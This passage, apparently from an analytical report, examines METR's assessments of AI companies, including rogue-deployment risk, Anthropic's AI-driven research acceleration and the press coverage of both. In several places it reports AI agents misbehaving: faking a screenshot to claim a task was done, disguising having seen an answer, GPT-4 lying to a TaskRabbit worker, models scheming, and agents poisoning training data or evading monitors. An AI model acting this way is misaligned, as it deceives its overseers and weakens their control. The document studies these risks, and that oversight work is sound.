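Even a copy that lasted a year would have gained very little. To take over, AI systems would need computers and money that their developer couldn't cut off. They would also have to withstand governments and other companies, which would have their own AI systems, and keep humans from ever regaining control. An agent that can start a rogue deployment today may still be very far from being able to take over.

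A brief deployment can still matter. Suppose the copy spends its only night adding a few hundred examples to the next model's training data. Staff delete the copy in the morning and think they have solved the problem, but the examples remain. On METR's scale, this deployment was minimal because it was small and easy to remove. Anthropic's list of pathways covers the danger better because it includes poisoned training data and hidden flaws in code, and Anthropic's August argument treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. The ability to survive a shutdown is a good measure of how close agents are to holding power by themselves, but a poor measure of the damage they could do before the shutdown.

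### The forecast and the missing repeat

METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months "absent stronger alignment, security, and monitoring", as quoted by Futurism. The companies could therefore prevent this by improving their defences faster than their agents improved. METR's document was published in May but described agents from February and March, so part of the period it warned about had already passed.

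Later events are consistent with the forecast but do not confirm it. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI's agents hacked through several systems for two months before anyone realised. For most of that time, however, there was no active investigation for them to evade. In November, Kinniment and colleagues described rapid progress in public models, which supports METR's assumption about capabilities but does not show whether the companies' safeguards kept up.

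The May assessment has other gaps. It covered only four companies, leaving out xAI, the Chinese developers and Amazon, although METR had run a pilot project with Amazon. METR's public conclusions apply to the four as a group, so readers can't tell which company's monitoring was weakest. The assessment looked at agents that act against their operators' intentions, so it doesn't cover an executive or a thief who orders agents to do harm. Its main conclusions also barely cover authorised agents that deliberately do their assigned work badly. If a company asks an agent to check the next model for dangerous behaviour and the agent deliberately overlooks some, that doesn't count as a rogue deployment, because the company authorised the agent to do the work.

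METR had planned to repeat such assessments regularly, but it does not seem to have published a second one by the end of November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers only one company and is about how much AI is speeding up research there, so it is not a repeat. A repeat would need several companies to cooperate at once, and the company whose safeguards had fallen furthest behind would have the most to lose by agreeing.

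## Judging how far AI is speeding up its own development

From August to October 2026, METR studied how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the change was due to AI. Evaluators watch the speed of research because faster research, though not dangerous in itself, leaves a company less time to notice a new danger and prepare for it.

### Why the pace of research matters

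Suppose the company with the repair agent expects its agents to be able to evade its monitoring in two years, and needs 18 months to build a better monitor. That leaves six months to spare. If AI progress doubles in speed but the new monitor still takes 18 months, the agents will gain that ability in one year, and the company will spend six months relying on a monitor that they can evade.

AI might speed up work on the monitor too. If the new monitor took only nine months, the company would still finish in time, but with three months to spare instead of six. But safety work may not speed up as much as other research, because agents do best when they can easily check their progress. An agent can easily see whether a benchmark score has risen, but it is much harder to check whether a monitor would catch an agent that was trying to hide.

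Faster research may also lead to further acceleration, because better models can help build still better ones. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that, according to some economic models, automating AI research could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which The Indian Express defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. A company could run out of time to prepare long before AI can do this.

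### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic treats automated research as a separate source of risk, with its own early warning threshold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes the threshold as a "dramatic acceleration", meaning AI progress goes twice as fast.

"Twice as fast" could mean twice the company's pace in some earlier period, or twice what its pace would be today without AI. The two are the same only if nothing else has changed. If the company has also hired better researchers or had a lucky idea, it could be moving at twice its old pace with AI accounting for only part of the increase.

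The tenfold speed-up that METR used as its threshold when judging GPT-5 may be closer to Anthropic's threshold than it looks. METR's number referred to how fast researchers work, and AI progress also depends on things that faster researchers can't speed up much, such as the computing power for experiments. Redwood's best guess was that if labour at Anthropic went four times as fast, AI progress would go about 1.75 times as fast. If the same relationship (a power law with an exponent of about 0.4) held for larger speed-ups, a tenfold gain in labour would make progress about 2.5 times as fast, though this calculation stretches a rough guess a long way.

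### The February report and its staff survey

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research in any field. METR replied in May that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Part of its criticism was about Anthropic's staff survey. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the overly coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative.

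A miscounted answer can matter in a small survey, though it would hardly affect a large one. Even a unanimous result from a small survey proves little. For example, if a fifth of a company's researchers thought a model could replace a colleague, there would still be about an 11% chance that none of ten randomly chosen researchers said so.

METR's more important objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A model that can't replace any researcher might still help all of them work much faster. The company could then run out of time to prepare while truthfully reporting that humans were still doing the research.

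METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, though it said it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in the report. But by May, METR's own evaluations indicated that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and there were no public reports of it automating one. Anthropic had therefore reached a conclusion that METR thought was right, but hadn't shown why it was right. This is a problem because Anthropic may have to judge its next model before anyone outside the company has used it.

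The report also relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs that progress was speeding up. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but did not review whether the company was right to withhold it. METR recommended a larger survey with different framing and finer answer options, and wanted Anthropic to report other evidence that would reveal any acceleration sooner.

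### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, describing its models as of 15 July. It rated the risk from automated research as low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company was less confident in that rating because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models now scored too well for the tests to be informative. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its products, and that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

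METR read a private version of the report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But in the private version, Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

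METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to an Associated Press story published by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

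METR's criticism seems fair. Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, so it wasn't false. But nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and "not yet" suggests that Anthropic knew it was below the threshold, when it privately thought it might be above. The public might not have learned of this doubt if METR hadn't already been working inside the company. thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

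METR could consistently say that the risk was low and that the models may have crossed the threshold, because an early warning threshold is useful only if a company reaches it before the danger is high. But METR's judgement was 16 weeks out of date when it was published. In 16 weeks, a company working at twice its former pace makes as much progress as it used to make in about 32. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training two more internal models, codenamed Model 3 and Model 4, by the time METR published.

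### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research speed on the same day as the review. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR had far more evidence here than for any verdict on a single model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's summary of this evidence. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for internal models, and records of how efficiently it trained them and how much computing power it used. METR also saw Anthropic's headcount, which staff had contributed which advances, how much code they produced and how much the company spent on running AI agents. It read internal surveys, as well as documents on research that AI had done autonomously.

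METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. METR and Anthropic agreed in advance to cover a wide range of topics but not the most sensitive ones, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. METR met often with the two Anthropic researchers it considered the company's best informed on measuring acceleration, who collected data for it and did some of the analysis. Their help probably made the work much better, since an outsider could easily misread such records, but it meant that METR learned about the evidence partly through employees of the company it was assessing.

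METR concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. These numbers are METR's subjective judgement, not a calculated confidence interval. The METR staff on the project disagreed among themselves, but most held the "around twice" view, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of the assessment.

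METR had reasons to expect a smaller change. Research usually gets harder as people use up the easier ideas, and AI progress has depended heavily on the growth of computing power. A company would therefore probably need a notable increase in something other than computing power to speed up a lot. METR reached its conclusion despite these reasons, which makes it more credible, but readers can't see most of the evidence.

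### The benchmark growth rate

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to NewsBreak's copy of the Associated Press story, METR said Anthropic appeared to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year "as they did between October 2023 and October 2025".

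That doesn't mean the models became twice as capable. The confidence interval also leaves out some of the uncertainty, because it takes METR's method of analysis as given. Bot Mutiny reports that other methods gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

Epoch AI faced many such choices when it studied whether AI progress in general has accelerated. An analyst can include only models that beat all their predecessors or only the main numbered releases, and can assume that progress stays flat between releases or rises steadily. Epoch tried four ways of preparing the data and eight shapes of curve. It warns that a company that releases models more often can appear to be progressing faster, even if it isn't.

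Unreleased models make a large difference to METR's estimate. METR's figure was higher than the acceleration of 1.7 given in Claude Haiku 5.5's system card because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). thezvi thinks that the public models alone could still be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but that the internal models rule this out.

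Including internal models is right in principle, because the question is how fast Anthropic is progressing, and its releases lag behind its research. But all the models have to be dated the same way. Suppose a company steadily gains 10 points a year and releases each model three months after training it. If an analyst dates one model by its release, and a model trained a year later by the end of its training, the year's progress will seem to have taken nine months. The company will appear to have sped up by a third when its pace hasn't changed. Counting internal models could inflate METR's estimate in this way unless METR dated the older models on the same basis.

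The acceleration fell from 1.9 for Anthropic's models alone to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One explanation METR offered is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, making the recent rise look too steep. That would imply a smaller acceleration at Anthropic. The other is that Anthropic may have tuned its models to benchmarks less than its rivals did, in which case its own record would be a better guide than the combined one. That would be compatible with the full 1.9. The lower figure is a good reason not to apply 1.9 to the whole industry.

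METR listed other ways it could be wrong, which the uncutnews.ch reprint includes. It might have overestimated the acceleration because AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It might have underestimated the acceleration because some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and because growth in AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

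Of these, the concentration on verifiable tasks seems to matter most for judging danger. Success at hacking is easy to verify, so rapid progress on verifiable tasks is a bad sign for hacking risk. But a doubled growth rate in AECI doesn't show that agents are also improving twice as fast at strategy and stealth, where METR had found them much weaker.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

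METR was confident that growth in Anthropic's training compute had not accelerated, and so could not explain why Anthropic's progress had sped up. Compute could still account for a large part of that progress.

That leaves AI assistance, new ideas, more staff and better data as possible causes. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from AI, though Bot Mutiny reports that METR called this judgement substantially uncertain. METR thought that other causes had probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, and that AI's contribution had grown since. AI had so far contributed mostly by assisting people, but METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

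Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model said on average that AI made them around 12 times as productive. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals don't make a company faster by the same factor.

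METR has good reason to distrust such answers. In its early 2025 trial, programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had cut their working time by 20%, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. They therefore overestimated their speed with AI by about half. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

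For a second study, METR recruited 10 of the original programmers and 47 others, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. But METR (2026) reported that wider use of AI had made it harder to measure productivity task by task. Part of the difficulty is that a programmer who supervises several agents at once no longer spends a clearly defined amount of time on any one task.

Counting code avoids asking people how they feel, but raises other problems. A note from METR (2026) estimates a researcher's gain with a standard formula from economics:

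researcher speed-up = M^β

Here M is the factor by which code output has grown, and β is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI. If code output is eight times as high and coding used to take half the researcher's time, the researcher gets 2.83 times as much done. Other versions of the calculation, in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, give between 2.33 and 2.66.

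According to the note, AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same purpose, and some of that code is barely useful. If half of the code in the example is useless, M falls from eight to four and the gain falls to two. If only a quarter is useful, the gain is about 1.4. Even a correct figure for individual researchers would have to be converted into one for the whole company's progress.

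Redwood's guess about how labour affects progress gives a rough way to compare these numbers. On the same power law, if everyone at Anthropic really worked 12 times as fast, progress would be about 2.7 times as fast, which is more than METR found from all causes together. For progress to be 1.7 times as fast, labour would need to be about 3.7 times as fast, so the answers in the Slack polls would then be about three times too high. Redwood had been similarly sceptical of the claims about Mythos. It estimated at the time, with low confidence, that labour at Anthropic was only about 1.55 times as fast, which on this formula would make progress about 1.2 times as fast.

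### Whether Anthropic crossed the threshold

METR's central figures are a pace 1.9 times the old one and an AI share of 80% of the increase. AI therefore accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Other causes account for the remaining 0.18.

Comparing today's pace with what it would be without AI gives a slightly different result, about 1.6. On the same figures, Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace and would be moving at 1.18 times that pace without AI, and the result is the ratio of the two. This assumes that AI contributed nothing to the old pace. It probably contributed a little, which would raise the result somewhat.

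| Basis for the overall pace | Pace compared with before | Pace with only AI's part of the increase | Pace compared with having no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Low end of METR's 95% interval | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| METR's central estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| High end of METR's 95% interval | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold therefore depends a lot on what its factor of two refers to. If it refers to the overall pace compared with the past, METR's estimate is so close to two that Anthropic may well have done so. If only the part due to AI counts, the central estimate is clearly below two. If AI were still responsible for 80% of the increase, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times the past pace before AI's part alone doubled the past pace, and about 2.7 times before the overall pace was twice what it would be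 without AI.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wasn't on the project, read her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy and wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold (quoted by thezvi). The formal review called this only plausible, but it covered the models of July, when the evidence was weaker.

The overall pace is the better measure for deciding how soon to have safeguards ready. The company with the repair agent has the same amount of time to build its monitor whether its research sped up because of AI or because it hired a brilliant engineer, so a threshold that counted only AI's share could miss a shortage of time. AI's share matters more for predicting what happens next, because models that speed up research can produce successors that speed it up further, while the gain from hiring an engineer doesn't compound in this way. Anthropic would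 do better to publish both figures.

### Whether anything will slow it down

The parts of research that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole can go. Suppose people's work takes up 60% of a research project's time and waiting for experiments to run takes the other 40%. If AI makes the people 12 times as fast, their work shrinks from 60% to 5% of the original time, and the project goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if their work took no time, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast. Further gains would require more computers, or experiments that need less computing power.

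METR looked for such bottlenecks at Anthropic and saw no evidence that limits on better algorithms, computing power for training or experiments, or data would significantly slow progress over the next 12 months. It concluded there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration as the models improved. But METR's understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it said it was not confident in its assessment.

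This is probably the most alarming finding in the assessment, and one of the hardest to judge from outside. If AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research but experiments were about to become the limit, the pace might level off there. Without such a limit, research could go on to become much faster. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so readers can't tell how close any of them was. METR's doubts are a reason to take the finding to mean that no obstacles are known, which is weaker than evidence that none exist.

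Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said in a response quoted by ETV Bharat that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He noted METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, and that the pace could by default accelerate further.

### What Anthropic removed

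METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version, a much wider right than it accepted in October for METR's embedded evaluators. McCandlish said the assessment had begun well before that arrangement and was separate from it, so the redactions don't show how the October terms will work in practice.

METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it said Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the confidential details it removed might help rival companies go faster. METR could say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to leave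 out.

METR admitted that the published assessment does not make the evidence transparent, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine the evidence. So even a reader who trusts METR completely can't be sure another competent evaluator would have reached the same conclusion from the same evidence.

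McCandlish defended the redactions. He said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, but he was still weighing it.

The argument about a roadmap is serious, but it justifies redacting methods better than it justifies redacting results. If a particular training method had doubled the pace, publishing it could leave every company with less time to prepare. KSL reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration, but a rival would learn much less from a more precise estimate of speed than from an account of how Anthropic achieved it. Some numbers could still reveal a method indirectly, and only someone who has seen them can say which. Anthropic could address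 this by letting a second evaluator read the full report and state publicly whether it agrees, which would reveal nothing new to competitors.

McCandlish also promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing, along with new safety and security measures and an account of where it stands against its policy. To settle the disagreement over the threshold, Anthropic would have to state which two rates of progress it is comparing, which it could do without disclosing any of the evidence it removed from METR's report.

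## How companies, press, forecasters and governments respond

Most people will never read METR's assessment of Anthropic. They hear about such findings from a news story, a podcast or the company itself. These accounts tend to leave out the evaluator's caveats, and they can be more frightening or more comforting than the original.

### The TaskRabbit story

The best-known example comes from the tests of GPT-4 that ARC, METR's predecessor, ran in early 2023. In one, the model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. It asked for help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. The worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether it was a robot. The researchers had the model reason aloud, and it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved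 the puzzle.

OpenAI described the exchange in the document it published with GPT-4, and news stories soon reported that the model had hired a human and lied to him on its own. ARC's own record of the experiment shows that people did much more than these stories suggested. A researcher suggested TaskRabbit and carried out the model's actions on the site, because the model couldn't use a web browser. The excuse seems to have been the model's own idea, but inventing a lie once a person has led you to a situation where it would help is much easier than planning the whole operation.

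The press was only partly responsible for this. OpenAI's short account mentioned that someone had prompted the model to reason aloud, but left out that a person was operating the browser and had suggested the site, so even a journalist who copied it faithfully would have misled readers. Many retellings also left out the conclusion that GPT-4 was probably not yet capable of replicating autonomously.

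### A test that METR never ran

Two years later, a short article on a Czech site about Android phones misreported METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 in the opposite direction. The article, *Vyhubení lidstva odloženo! Agent o3 od OpenAI zatím svět neovládne* (Indra, 2025), announced that the extinction of humanity had been postponed. Indra wrote that METR has a scale of "Autonomy Safety Levels" and that o3 fell short of the third, ASL-3, which he defined as the ability to replicate and gather resources without help.

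METR has no such scale. ASLs belong to Anthropic's policy, which doesn't cover OpenAI's models. METR's evaluation of o3 had no pass mark either. METR reported the length of the tasks o3 could complete and how often it cheated. Indra also expanded HCAST, METR's task collection, as "Human-Competitive Agent Simulation Tasks", when it stands for Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks. Somebody seems to have guessed what the abbreviations meant and then based a test on one of the guesses.

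Parts of Indra's article are accurate, including that o3 looked for shortcuts and that METR took this into account. But the article is much more reassuring than METR was, because a reader would conclude that tests had shown o3 to be incapable of dangerous autonomy. METR's position was that its results didn't indicate significant catastrophic risk, and that outsiders who test a model only after training can't offer much assurance.

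### The two halves of the May finding

METR reported in May 2026 that agents at four companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation (a "rogue deployment"), but couldn't keep a large one hidden or running against serious opposition. The first half of this finding is alarming and the second is reassuring, so quoting only one is accurate but misleading.

Secure AI Now's newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, which urges Congress to make such assessments compulsory, opens with the alarming half. It does include the other half, and METR's caution that it had not found agents with coherent long-term goals. It also gives details that justify some alarm. In 16% of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks, the agent cheated. One agent faked a screenshot of a web app to prove that it had finished. Another accidentally saw the correct answer to an estimation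 task, then widened its confidence interval so that the result wouldn't look suspiciously precise.

The article's opening overstates the evidence it describes. It says the companies' monitoring systems can be defeated with relatively simple techniques, but this finding came from an exercise at Anthropic alone, in which a human expert carried out the attacks. Secure AI Now acknowledges later in the article that agents couldn't yet carry out the attacks reliably by themselves. The article also says the agents lacked the means, motive and opportunity six months earlier. This may be true, but the article calls METR's assessment probably the first of its kind, which would mean there was no earlier one to compare it with.

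The article also argues that only a lack of ability keeps agents that cheat to finish tasks from subverting oversight to stay autonomous. METR's evidence doesn't establish this. An agent that fakes a screenshot is trying to get a task marked as complete. A more capable agent might just fake better screenshots, or it might disable the monitor if that were the easiest way to get the task marked as complete. Which it does depends on what training has taught it to pursue.

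### How one news story lost a caveat

The Associated Press story about METR's November assessment was fairly careful. It said the findings came with many caveats, and one of the fuller copies, NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, mentioned the disagreements within METR's team. But the story's first sentence said Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly, and the restriction to "well-specified tasks" appeared only later.

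The story was less accurate about bottlenecks. In ETV Bharat's version, the researchers "found there were no 'bottlenecks'" holding Anthropic back. METR had written that it "did not see convincing evidence" of significant bottlenecks taking effect within 12 months, and that it might be missing some. The story presented a lack of convincing evidence as a finding that no bottlenecks existed. Infobae kept the distinction and reported that METR wasn't confident in the conclusion. ETV Bharat's page also reproduced METR's post, so readers could have noticed the difference.

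### Forecasters and commentators on the November assessment

People who follow AI for a living mostly read METR's own text, but they disagreed about what to conclude. Ryan Greenblatt changed his mind the most. He had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reported that Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong and that the assessment makes him think superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is much more likely within one to two years. His colleague Buck Shlegeris put the chance that companies build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three, and thinks AI systems would then probably take over.

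Greenblatt and Shlegeris both work at Redwood Research, and Greenblatt had worked under contract with METR that summer, so they are not independent of METR or of each other. Greenblatt's reversal still deserves some weight, because forecasters are usually reluctant to admit that they were badly wrong.

Zvi Mowshowitz, the independent blogger behind thezvi, changed his views only slightly and was surprised that anyone was surprised. Anthropic's staff had been saying for months that their research was accelerating, and six weeks earlier the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. He has a point, but a company about to sell shares has reasons to describe its research as fast. An outside group that, by Mowshowitz's own account, hadn't expected much acceleration is more credible. Mowshowitz also thinks nobody should build superintelligence at present, and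 he draws stronger conclusions from the evidence than METR does, writing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold, but she wasn't giving METR's verdict. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR wrote that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold hadn't been crossed by 15 July. That doesn't contradict Cotra, who had evidence up to October, but a headline attributing her view to METR would be wrong.

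The most detailed objection that Rodriguez reports came from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book on threats to humanity's survival treats AI as one of the largest. He pointed out that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs usually give a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for this, he gets a speed-up of about 1.4 times.

Suppose a company's scores usually rise by 10 points a year but rose by 19 in the past year. That looks like a 1.9-fold speed-up. If 5 of those points came from one unusually large run, only 14 remain, and the speed-up is 1.4-fold. But this subtraction is unfair if the usual 10 points also include jumps from large runs, because removing only the latest jump makes past progress look too fast by comparison.

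Shlegeris replied that the benchmark scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. That is true, and METR said the redacted evidence made it take the finding more seriously. But unlike Ord's objection, which anyone can check, this reply depends on evidence that hardly anyone can see. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to use public data to test whether Anthropic had merely been catching up with its rivals. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but, according to Rodriguez, came away convinced.

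Others accept the doubling but question what people infer from it. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considered the central finding significant but thought it unclear how far it applies beyond tasks with clear answers. He also asked what should count as AI-driven self-improvement.

Rodriguez said that if the speed-up keeps climbing, two years of progress could take six months, then three months, then six weeks. The pace would rise from 2 to 4 to 8 to about 17 times the old rate, which requires each gain to be about twice as large as the one before. If each gain were instead half as large as the last, the pace would go from 2 to 2.5 to 2.75 times the old rate and never reach 3. METR has measured a single gain, from 1 to about 2, which is consistent with either path. The lack of known bottlenecks is some reason to worry about the faster path, but nobody has yet observed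 the gains getting larger from one generation of models to the next.

A forecast by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, has a similar weakness. Anthropic's figures show the share of research that Claude leads rising from almost nothing to about a quarter between February and August. Todd extrapolated from them and concluded that research could plausibly be near full automation by the end of 2027. But companies probably hand over the easiest tasks first, so the last quarter may take much longer than the first.

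### What companies do with a verdict

Companies most often respond to an evaluator's verdict by citing it. OpenAI summarised ARC's or METR's conclusions in the documents it published with GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5. More people see the finding this way, but the company decides how much space to give it and what to put next to it, as the TaskRabbit story shows.

Sometimes a record shows that an evaluator's comments changed what a company wrote. METR's questions in 2025 led Anthropic to correct its account of how training had affected its models' reasoning. OpenAI published a list of the recommendations it had adopted from outside reviewers of gpt-oss.

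In other cases, it is unclear whether the evaluator influenced the company. Anthropic revised its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 while METR was reviewing it, but METR's published summary doesn't attribute the revisions to its feedback. In May, METR criticised the argument behind Anthropic's rating of the risk from automated research. Anthropic expressed less confidence in August, but the reason it gave was that its tests had become too easy for its models.

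There is even less evidence that a verdict has delayed a release. The closest case is from 2025, when Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic published this advice in its system card and released a later version. But its own testers had found related problems, which the company said it had largely fixed, so it might not have released the early version anyway. In the exchange that thezvi reprinted, Dario Amodei also cited the delay of Mythos as evidence that Anthropic takes costly precautions, but he credited the company's own judgement rather than an outside evaluator's.

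Anthropic's handling of its acceleration threshold in autumn 2026 is the hardest case to interpret. Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares, in an article that is co-credited to a bot but quotes the documents directly. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

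Anthropic based this determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. An expected doubling is enough, because the policy applies when the company will "observe or expect" one. The policy compares the current pace both with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. METR's central figures imply that both ratios were still below two, so the observed pace alone probably didn't meet the threshold, but the expected pace may well have. The day before the filing, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

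METR may have influenced the decision. Anthropic had to read METR's draft to redact it, so it knew the findings before 5 November. But it had also been analysing the same data itself, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to update its warnings to investors. The wording Zinner quotes does not credit METR. The order of events doesn't show whether Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion without METR.

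It is also unclear what the determination will change, since Anthropic said in the filing only that it was "evaluating the implications". The policy describes plans for this stage, including recording all critical AI development activity and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and models. It also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Readers of the press could easily have thought that something more dramatic had happened. Playtech ran the headline *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* ("Anthropic has sounded the alarm about AI that can improve itself"), although the article explained that there was no evidence that the company had built such a system.

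### What governments ask of evaluators

METR could examine Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee. This may not make outside scrutiny more dependable, because the accord is voluntary, can't be enforced in court and has no rules on how the auditor should work. A company could comply by hiring a firm that reports only to the board, since the accord doesn't require auditors to disclose anything to the public.

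Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. The fixed schedule helps because a company can't wait for a flattering moment and everyone will notice if it skips a year. The start date is less helpful, because a company working at twice its old pace will make more progress between November 2026 and January 2028 than it used to make in two years.

Requiring an audit also doesn't guarantee that the public learns what the auditor found. Listed companies in the US have to publish their financial auditor's opinion but not the working papers behind it. If AI auditors published only an opinion, readers would have a conclusion and little to check it against, much as they did with METR's November assessment. That may be tolerable in accounting, where auditors follow shared standards and can lose their licences, but AI evaluators have no agreed standards yet.

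California's AB 1405 addresses auditors through a public register. A register mostly requires assessors to disclose who they are and what kind of work they do, rather than their findings about any company. That would still help readers tell an established evaluator from a new firm set up by a developer's friends, but it wouldn't give either one access to AI companies.

Congress could override state measures like these. Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill would have overridden much state law, which is one of thezvi's complaints about it. By early December, Amodei had published a second essay on pacing the frontier, with a five-part proposal for federal legislation, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. President Trump, meanwhile, had rejected a slowdown, The Indian Express reported.

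Mowshowitz, following the journalist Kelsey Piper, made the simpler suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read METR's full report. Anthropic's worry about helping its rivals is a much weaker reason to withhold the details from legislators, who would read them in confidence, than from the public. A subpoena would also let someone with legal power judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

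### Whether evaluators cause alarm or lend credibility

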